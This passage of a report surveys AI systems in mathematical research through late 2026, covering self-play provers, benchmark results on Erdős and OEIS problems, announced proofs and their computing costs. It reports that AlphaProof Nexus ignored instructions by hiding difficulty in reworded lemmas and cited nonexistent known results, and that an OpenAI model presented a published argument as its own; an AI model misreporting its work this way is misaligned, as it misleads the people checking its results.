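This is progress from axioms alone, but it only reaches the first exercises of a textbook. Minimo can't store what it proves, so every proof starts from the axioms, and it mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, it began with statements such as *e* = *e*, where *e* is the operation that changes nothing. The conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where both sides easily simplify to *e*.

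Storing theorems would create another problem. Minimo lists every possible step before choosing one, so a large library would make this very slow. Poesia and colleagues think that a system without these two limits might improve itself at a pace limited only by computing power, which the second step of the general claim requires.

The Self-play Theorem Prover, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, also pairs a conjecturer with a prover, but it starts from pretrained language models. Its conjecturer, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes it, learns to write theorems that the current prover can barely prove. Because the models learned a great deal of human mathematics in pretraining, the system can't show how much could be discovered from axioms alone. According to the same paper, most theory about self-play concerns opponents, whereas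 a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. So the success of self-play in Go is weak evidence that such a pair will keep improving.

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that another system, which combines conjecturing and proving in Lean, rediscovered a research-level theorem. The paper leaves deeper conjectures to future work.

### Keeping what it proves

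Ota and colleagues gave their system the library that Minimo lacked. The system works in the propositional logic described earlier, where each move either writes down an axiom or applies modus ponens. An attempt lasts at most seven moves, and the proof of A → A takes five. If an attempt produces a theorem, even one that wasn't the goal, the system trains on the moves that led to it and adds the theorem to its list of future goals.

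After each round of training, the system picks theorems to keep. It first discards special cases, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is just A → A with A → B in place of A. From the rest, it keeps those it has found before but can't reliably prove again. A stored theorem then counts as a single move, however long its proof was, so later attempts can get much further from the axioms in seven moves.

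After six rounds, the system had found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38. It had proofs for nine of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved about seven in the same formal system. This is weak evidence about which is better at logic, because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the other system made as many as 1.4 million moves in each round.

A more informative test gave GPT-5 the 38 theorems as lemmas, and it then solved more of the problems. For example, it had failed to prove A → (¬A → B), which says that a contradiction implies anything (¬ means "not"). With the lemmas, it found a proof that used two of them. One was the same principle with its assumptions in the other order. The other was (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))), which is axiom 2 with an unnecessary assumption D added. This second lemma helped even though it looks like the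 worthless theorems that a program can produce forever, and a person sorting theorems by eye might have thrown it away.

However, propositional logic is a very small part of mathematics. Anyone can settle a statement in it by trying every combination of true and false, although this takes very long when there are many variables. Ota and colleagues tested only this one axiom system, so their result doesn't show whether the method would work in number theory.

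### Recovering a concept from data

Poesia's and Ota's systems find theorems but don't define new concepts. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined induction with proof to see whether a machine could recover a concept that took mathematicians more than a century to develop.

In 1758, Leonhard Euler conjectured that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame, which has a hole through it, gives 0. Mathematicians eventually explained such exceptions with homology, an algebraic way of counting holes.

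The system studied surfaces made of triangles, including spheres and doughnut shapes. For each surface, one matrix recorded which corners belong to which edges, and another recorded which edges belong to which triangles. One agent fitted formulas to these data and proposed them as conjectures, earning its largest reward when an automatic prover could prove one. A second agent controlled which surfaces the first one received and lost points when a proof succeeded. People supplied the size and rank (number of independent rows) of each matrix, along with basic facts of linear algebra, but not Euler's formula or any measure of holes.

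To see what the system had to find, let *V*, *E* and *F* be the numbers of corners, edges and triangles, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the ranks of the two matrices. Homology uses three combinations of them:

- *b*₀ = *V* − *r*₁, the number of separate pieces
- *b*₁ = *E* − *r*₁ − *r*₂, which is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a doughnut
- *b*₂ = *F* − *r*₂, which is 1 for both

The ranks cancel in *b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂, leaving *V* − *E* + *F*. The proof takes one line given the definitions, so most of the difficulty is in thinking of them.

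The full system produced statements that connected Euler's formula with homology. On the simplest data, about 2.5% of its statements contained *V* − *E* + *F* and 5.7% contained *b*₁. When Aggarwal and colleagues used formula fitting alone, none of the 750 statements contained either. When they kept both agents but removed the reward for proofs, the share with *b*₁ fell to 3.2%, while the share with Euler's expression hardly changed. This suggests that feedback from proofs can help a system find concepts that are hard to see in the data.

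But the system made 410 statements in that test, and only about 23 contained *b*₁. The researchers could pick them out because they already knew the answer. In an unexplored field, nobody would know which statements to look at. Aggarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that describing surfaces by matrices was itself a historical breakthrough, and the system received its data in that form.

### Measures of interest

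Szegedy knew of no way to define which statements are interesting, but later systems use rough substitutes. Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover use difficulty, favoring statements the prover can barely prove. Difficulty is easy to compute and suits training, but a statement can be hard simply because it is long and messy, as Minimo's last conjectures were.

Ota's system favours theorems that are hard to prove again, on the assumption that they will save work later. Adding a theorem to the library and counting how many more problems the prover solves tests this directly. However, the result depends on the problems. A system that explores a worthless area of mathematics will store lemmas that are useful only there.

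Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a related measure based on compression, which divides the length of a theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement. Fermat's last theorem would score very high, since it fits on one line and its known proof fills more than a hundred pages. But there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest proof, and a statement about the trillionth digit of pi would also score high, because it is short and takes a huge calculation to prove.

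One measure of a definition's value compares the length of a whole library before and after adding it. Suppose a 40-symbol expression occurs 100 times and a definition replaces it with a single symbol. The occurrences shrink from 4,000 symbols to 100, and the definition itself takes 40, so the library becomes 3,860 symbols shorter. If the expression occurred only once, the definition would make the library slightly longer. Human mathematics seems to compress unusually well, so this measure may partly capture what people value.

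The other approach is to learn taste from what people have written. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds conjectures from the mathematical literature. Some of its agents propose conjectures with partial arguments for or against them, and others criticize their validity and value for research.

Long and colleagues tested whether the system could anticipate real results. For each of 20 papers published after 2023, they gave it material from seven earlier papers and compared its conjectures with the later paper's results. It scored 69 out of 100 on average, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. However, they chose the earlier papers with the later result in mind, which narrowed the search. Some of the results might also have been in the language models' training data if it included text from after 2023, although this could have helped the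 simpler system too.

They then had MECA write 100 new conjectures and gave an automatic prover five hours for each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. They judged that only ten of those 54 were badly stated or gave a prover too little to work with. The system can therefore write precise problems of reasonable difficulty, but the test doesn't show that mathematicians would care about the answers.

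An earlier attempt to find "major" conjectures shows how little we can learn about this from automatic checks. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 20 of its candidates were well-formed statements in Lean, and that neither a search of Mathlib nor an automatic tactic could immediately prove any of them. But any well-formed false statement would also pass these checks. Wong and colleagues treat the checks as tests of novelty and triviality, not as final judgements.

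### Is choosing the question the real bottleneck?

One could object that proof search automates the easier half of mathematics, since Lean can reject a bad proof but no program can tell whether a question is worth asking. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that provers alone don't amount to autonomous mathematicians, because research requires people to keep reformulating their questions. Barkeshli and colleagues write that nobody knows what a discovery system should optimize. Even Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis took up a question that Riemann asked in 1859.

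The objection is weaker if the aim is only to improve the prover. Practice problems don't have to interest anyone if they teach the prover something, which people can test on problems it has never seen. Minimo passed this test on a small scale, and Ota's lemmas helped a completely different model. People have also posed many questions that are still open, so a prover could be useful for a long time without generating new ones.

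Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest a way to reward new concepts without defining what makes them interesting. Someone picks a large class of problems, such as equations that need whole-number solutions, and a program draws new ones from it indefinitely. The system must solve each one or show that it is inherently hard to solve. A new concept is valuable if it helps the system solve more problems. People would still have to choose the class, but only once.

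This would not guarantee mathematics that people want. Barkeshli and colleagues consider the possibility that nothing in the structure of mathematics marks out the part that people value. An AI system would then have to learn human interests before it could discover mathematics that people recognize as worthwhile. In a 1947 lecture that Aggarwal and colleagues quote, Alan Turing similarly said that a machine would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. If so, the pace of that part of the work would depend on how quickly mathematicians can read and judge the results, which more computing would not change.

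## What have AI systems proved that people had not?

By late November 2026, AI systems had settled more than a hundred open mathematical questions. Many were small conjectures that few people had worked on, but some were famous, including the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician and an AI system proved together. The companies that build the systems announced most of the famous results, usually without saying how often the system had failed. Tests that fix a list of problems in advance and report every failure therefore give a better idea of what the systems can do.

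### Tests that count the failures

Several of these tests use problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. In September 2026 it contained 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some are central to whole fields, but others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once someone tried. A count of solved Erdős problems therefore means little unless we know which ones were solved.

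Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines AlphaProof with a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini drafts proofs in Lean and marks each missing part with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the missing parts. A cheaper model compares the drafts and gives them ratings like those of chess players, and the search returns more often to drafts with high ratings. A proof counts only when it contains no placeholders.

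In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran this system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a Lean collection built by volunteers and researchers. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these nine statements belong to only seven problems. By their count, the system clearly resolved four of the seven, and whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density". The other two are still open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

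Problem 125, one of the four, shows what kind of argument the system could find. It concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to one that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

Some whole numbers can be written as a sum of distinct powers of 3 plus a sum of distinct powers of 4. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the share of whole numbers that can be written this way drops below any fixed level. Its proof uses powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4, such as 243 (3⁵) and 256 (4⁴). The powers of 3 below 243 add up to 121, and the powers of 4 below 256 add up to 85, which makes 206 in total. Any larger total must use a power that is at least 243, so no total falls from 207 to 242. Other close pairs of powers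 leave similar gaps, and the proof builds on them step by step to reduce the share.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at why the system failed on other problems. It often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that just reworded the original statement, even when told not to. It also left lemmas unproved on the grounds that they were known results, but some of these results didn't exist. A reader might miss such a gap in a prose proof, but Lean will not accept a proof with a placeholder.

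The same researchers tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of sequences such as the primes. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. Before attempting one, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 of them (9%), and people checked that these were correctly translated and new.

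General language models soon did better with much simpler tools. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave them the same 492 conjectures, along with Lean, a text editor and some mathematical software. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%. On a random sample of 100, with $200 for each, the newer Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. Adamczewski also tested models with access to 476,000 mathematics papers, which made no difference.

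These were mostly obscure conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues had asked Gemini to pick about 500 from a list of 2,649, avoiding famous problems and preferring good candidates for automatic proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the database entry for the sequence listed no references. Adamczewski did not recheck the translations, and a mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle than the original.

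For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom instead chose the unsolved Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He included only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, which gave a list of 68. Five models made one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

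| Problems | System and budget per problem | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| The same 492 | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Random 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5, $200 | 44 (44%) |
| 68 conjectures chosen by Bloom | GPT-6 Astra, $300 | 2 (3%) |
| The same 68 | Claude Fable 5, $300 | 0 |

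Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS sample but none of Bloom's conjectures, although it had a larger budget for each of Bloom's. The difference must come mostly from the problems themselves. Some of it may also come from having to formalize proofs in Lean. An argument about a well-studied problem is more likely to need theorems that Mathlib doesn't contain, so a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it.

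Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it resolved three more of the 68. Astra settled one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 of the others produced nothing. This suggests that most failures were not bad luck and that repeating the attempts would not help much. But two of the five resolved problems were each settled in only one of three attempts, so repetition sometimes helps.

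One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different totals, counting zero for the empty selection. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16 different totals, and the largest is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no, because with enough numbers the largest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

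AI systems do much better on problems that a person has already solved but not published. In the First Proof project, mathematicians supply such problems from their own current research. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, expert referees passed a proof from at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems. These problems all had short proofs, so they were more like a single step in a research paper than like Bloom's conjectures.

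### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

The first result to impress many mathematicians came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, a square grid gives nearly 2*n*, and a carefully scaled grid can exceed any fixed multiple of *n* once *n* is large enough. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any power greater than 1, even 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* raised to that power once *n* is large enough.

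The model constructed arrangements that beat *n* raised to some fixed power greater than 1, for arbitrarily large *n*. It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the fractions. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that many mathematicians thought the method novel enough for one of the field's top journals.

An unreleased OpenAI model found the disproof while the company was testing it on open problems. Nine mathematicians then checked and explained the argument. The original proof was 18 pages long, and a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

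In July, Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has an inverse, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant is a quantity computed from the derivatives of such a map. If it is never zero, the map has an inverse near every point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a single polynomial inverse that works everywhere.

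Alpöge's map has three variables and degree 7. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The map disproves the conjecture for three or more variables. According to Liu, experts care most about the two-variable case, which is still open.

Alpöge said that he found the map with Claude Fable 5. He did not say in his post how much he guided the search, but anyone can check the result by computing the determinant and evaluating the map at the right points. Other people verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Lean collection that AlphaProof Nexus used, reports that a formal proof also confirmed the result against a statement already in the collection. That statement was there first, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the counterexample.

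### Ten results and two more from Claude

On 1 August, OpenAI published results from an internal version of Astra on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each proof in Lean.

One of the problems generalizes a well-known puzzle, which is to show that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Equivalently, if every pair of six points is joined by a line in one of two colours, some triangle must have all its sides the same colour. With more colours, it takes more points to force such a triangle. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of the number of colours, which settles another Erdős problem.

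Another result concerns games in which two cooperating players answer a referee's questions without communicating, although they may share entangled quantum particles. If the players can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning every round shrinks as they play more rounds at the same time. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, and Astra proved that it shrinks exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and it had made little progress. This is one person's trial, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with Astra's lead on Bloom's list.

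Claude helped with two more results that month. On 12 August, Alpöge and two colleagues announced a set of Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians believe one exists for every size divisible by four, but nobody had found one for twelve of those sizes below 2,000, the smallest being 668. The new set covers all twelve. A program can check each table by comparing its rows.

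On 23 August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. It answers a question that Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. On the surface of an ordinary ball, one can use complex numbers as coordinates in overlapping regions so that the coordinates fit together smoothly. Hopf asked whether the same is possible on the six-dimensional sphere, and the manuscript constructs a way to do it. The mathematician Boris Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean, and the statement he formalized again matched one already in *Formal Conjectures*. In November, Liu said that experts found the construction plausible but were still examining it.

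### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made a much larger announcement on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts at once. An internal model produced them, and they list OpenAI as the author without naming any people. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the manuscripts included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse them.

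OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum for the share with problems, because a company representative said about half of the results had not been fully verified.

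Liu also reports that OSVerify, which uses one AI agent to propose errors in a proof and another to confirm them, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts he lists. OpenAI's own model had missed them. Liu works on such systems himself, and a mistake need not ruin a proof, so we can't conclude that most of the 722 are wrong. But it would be unwise to count an unformalized manuscript from the release as a proved theorem until an expert has read it.

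The release includes a manuscript with a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four-dimensional space. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one pointing in every direction. On a plane, such a set can have zero area. The conjecture is that it must still have the full dimension of the space it lies in, where dimension measures how the set fills space at smaller and smaller scales. Liu counts the proof among the results that, if correct, would be publishable in top journals and milestones in their area.

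Another manuscript, from OpenAI, claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying how many primes there are below a given number. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and is extended to complex values of *s*. The values of *s* at which the function is zero, called its zeros, determine how far the primes stray from their average frequency. The hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

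A limit of 7/8 is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of their number is off by at most about 10¹², ignoring some slowly growing factors. With a limit of 7/8, it could be off by about 10²¹.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. According to Liu, Alpöge said the method also works for the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions. He released the proof as a Lean formalization with a short explanatory note rather than as a conventional paper.

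Alpöge steered the work towards a particular approach, so the proof is not evidence that Claude would have succeeded if given only the statement.

It's harder to say who contributed the decisive idea. Mathematicians usually explain in a conventional paper why they tried an approach and where they got it from. Millions of lines of Lean give every logical step but don't record which ideas came from the mathematician, which came from the model and which they tried and abandoned. A full log of the exchanges between Alpöge and Claude would help settle this.

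In the four months between the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof, Alpöge also worked on the Hadamard matrices and the six-sphere. On the day of the Riemann announcement, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted another proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which nobody had independently checked when Liu wrote. A program can directly test a polynomial map, such as the Jacobian counterexample, or a table of signs, such as a Hadamard matrix, but the Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros and needs a general argument.

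Researchers who had evaluated these systems earlier in the year were much more cautious about the systems' abilities. In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that even most Erdős problems were out of reach, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory". In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on significant problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that the October release contained no solution to any Millennium Prize problem then outstanding, including the Riemann hypothesis.

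The Riemann proof does not contradict these measurements. On Bloom's list, Astra worked alone with $300 for each problem, while Alpöge, an expert, chose the approach and could use Anthropic's models. But a system that usually fails on hard problems can still succeed on a very hard one, especially if a specialist points it in the right direction, so it was a mistake to infer from the low success rates that AI would not solve the most famous problems for years.

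Hilton's forecast of a "vastly superhuman" system is harder to score. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so its difficulty far exceeds his standard of about ten years' human work. But Hilton described a system that succeeds reliably and without guidance. Astra did not resolve 63 of the conjectures on Bloom's list, which suggests that such a system did not yet exist in September 2026, although some of them might also take a person more than ten years.

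### Successes without the failures

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a general objection to this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom). He also complained that companies often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human guidance or how much of a solution was already in the literature. When OpenAI announced its ten results, Willison (2026) likewise remarked that the company had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

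An announcement of ten successes that omits the number of attempts could come from a system that nearly always fails or from one that succeeds almost half the time. Ten successes would take about 340 attempts at Astra's success rate on Bloom's list, but about 23 at Claude Fable 5's rate on the OEIS sample.

OpenAI partly answered the objection in October by publishing the number of problems it had tried. Dividing the 372 families of results by the roughly 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not a true success rate, because a family may contain several results or only partial ones, OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, and many of the proofs still need checking. The company did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

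Human guidance is also a form of selection. A mathematician who knows which problems are likely to be solvable, and which methods suit them, makes the model look more capable than it would be by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős problems and found more for formalization, literature searches and collaboration between people and AI than for AI systems working alone. Alpöge's run of successes may reflect his judgement, Claude's ability or a large number of attempts, and we can't tell how much each contributed without a list of everything he tried.

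However, selection affects only what we can infer about the success rate, not whether a proof is correct. The unit-distance result shows that an AI system can find a proof that people had failed to find, however many other problems OpenAI tried. But the claim that AI could improve at a pace set by computing alone depends on how often a system succeeds without help. The best evidence on that comes from tests such as Bloom's, where the success rate on important problems was 3% and only the newest model succeeded at all.

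### New ideas or old ones combined?

The other main objection is that some of the celebrated proofs depend on ideas people had already published. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* examines two of the ten August results. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. The model presented an argument in the proof as its own, but Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct.

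The second result is in group theory. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is "sofic", which roughly means that simpler, finite groups can approximate it. Astra found a group that is not. The key step in its proof combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, was stunned at first but found the result less original after reading it closely.

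OpenAI originally claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade, but it later changed that wording. The company told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper itself, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

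This argument is more convincing about credit than about ability. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper on groups, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Both papers had been available for seven years, but people had not combined them in this way. Much human mathematics also combines known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed.

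Some apparent discoveries only repeat earlier work. Liu gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro appeared to solve in January 2026, but which had been set in 2012 in the selection test for China's Olympiad team. Researchers in the fields of the August results raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work, which would be harder to trace.

This is less of a concern for the results from Bloom's list, because no solution to any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026. Astra also solved some of them in more than one way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also used three. A model that was only repeating its training data would be unlikely to produce several different solutions to the same conjecture.

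Still, how far AI systems can go depends partly on whether they can produce new ideas or only new combinations. A system that only combines published ideas could keep finding theorems for a long time, since nobody has read more than a small part of the literature. But it might slow down once it had used up the most productive combinations, unless people or machines kept adding new ideas. The August results mostly show skill at combining ideas, and give little evidence of whether these systems can also produce new ones.

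The unit-distance disproof is better evidence of a new idea, because mathematicians have already used it in other work. By 1 August, OpenAI had listed five later papers that drew on it. In one, Bloom and three colleagues disproved a form of the sum-product conjecture, which says that any large set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. Their disproof covers real numbers, but the original question about whole numbers is still open. That question is one of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list, and Astra did not resolve it.

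## How much computing does a hard proof take?

The known costs of settling open problems with AI range from less than $50 to several million dollars. The most expensive known case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. OpenAI published the number of agents it used, how many hours they ran and how much text they wrote.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. People use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to counteract this by smoothing out the motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers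 $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand while its core shrinks and speeds up. The energy can stay finite because the fast region gets so small. For example, if a region halved in every dimension while its speed doubled, its volume would fall to an eighth and its energy per unit volume would quadruple, so its total energy would halve.

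Allowing a force helps because a mathematician can choose a motion first, put it into the equations and treat whatever remains as the force. But if the motion has a singularity, the force will usually become infinite too, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. In OpenAI's proof, the terms that grow without limit cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether a singularity under an external force meets the terms of the prize. However, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

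On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof of the stronger claim that a singularity can form without any external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

### How OpenAI found its proof

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had been training since 28 August. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It then set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier problems. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with its group. Some groups tried to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove this.

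One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that a singularity can form in such a fluid, even without an external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used its coding tool Codex to pick the most useful ideas from each, and shared them with the others. It also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

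The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize the proof and check it in Lean.

People chose the target, decided after the Euler result to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and directed the exchange of ideas. The agents could also build on a published strategy. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce a singularity. Their method still needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that requirement.

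Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same strategy with Alpöge for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's models. By 22 August, they had a proof in Lean for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the 88 hours also exclude some of the pair's work.

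The rumour may also have helped by suggesting that the problem was within reach. Willison (2026) asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead a company to spend millions of dollars to get there first.

### The bill for Navier–Stokes

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they mostly worked separately. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, and together they ran for 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

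Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. This fits the executives' description and is several times the value of the prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

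The calculation is rough because the model was not Astra, and nobody outside the company knows what that model costs to run. It also leaves out input tokens, the text the agents read, which companies usually charge for too. AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours* gives a cost of more than $40 million in a headline but doesn't show how it was calculated. If output tokens made up that whole cost, their price would have to be about six times Astra's.

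The other problems took the remaining 170 billion tokens, worth $8.5 million at Astra's price. Probably only a small part of this went to the Euler proof. If the Euler agents generated tokens at about the same rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, their run would have cost less than $100,000.

### Cheap successes and expensive failures

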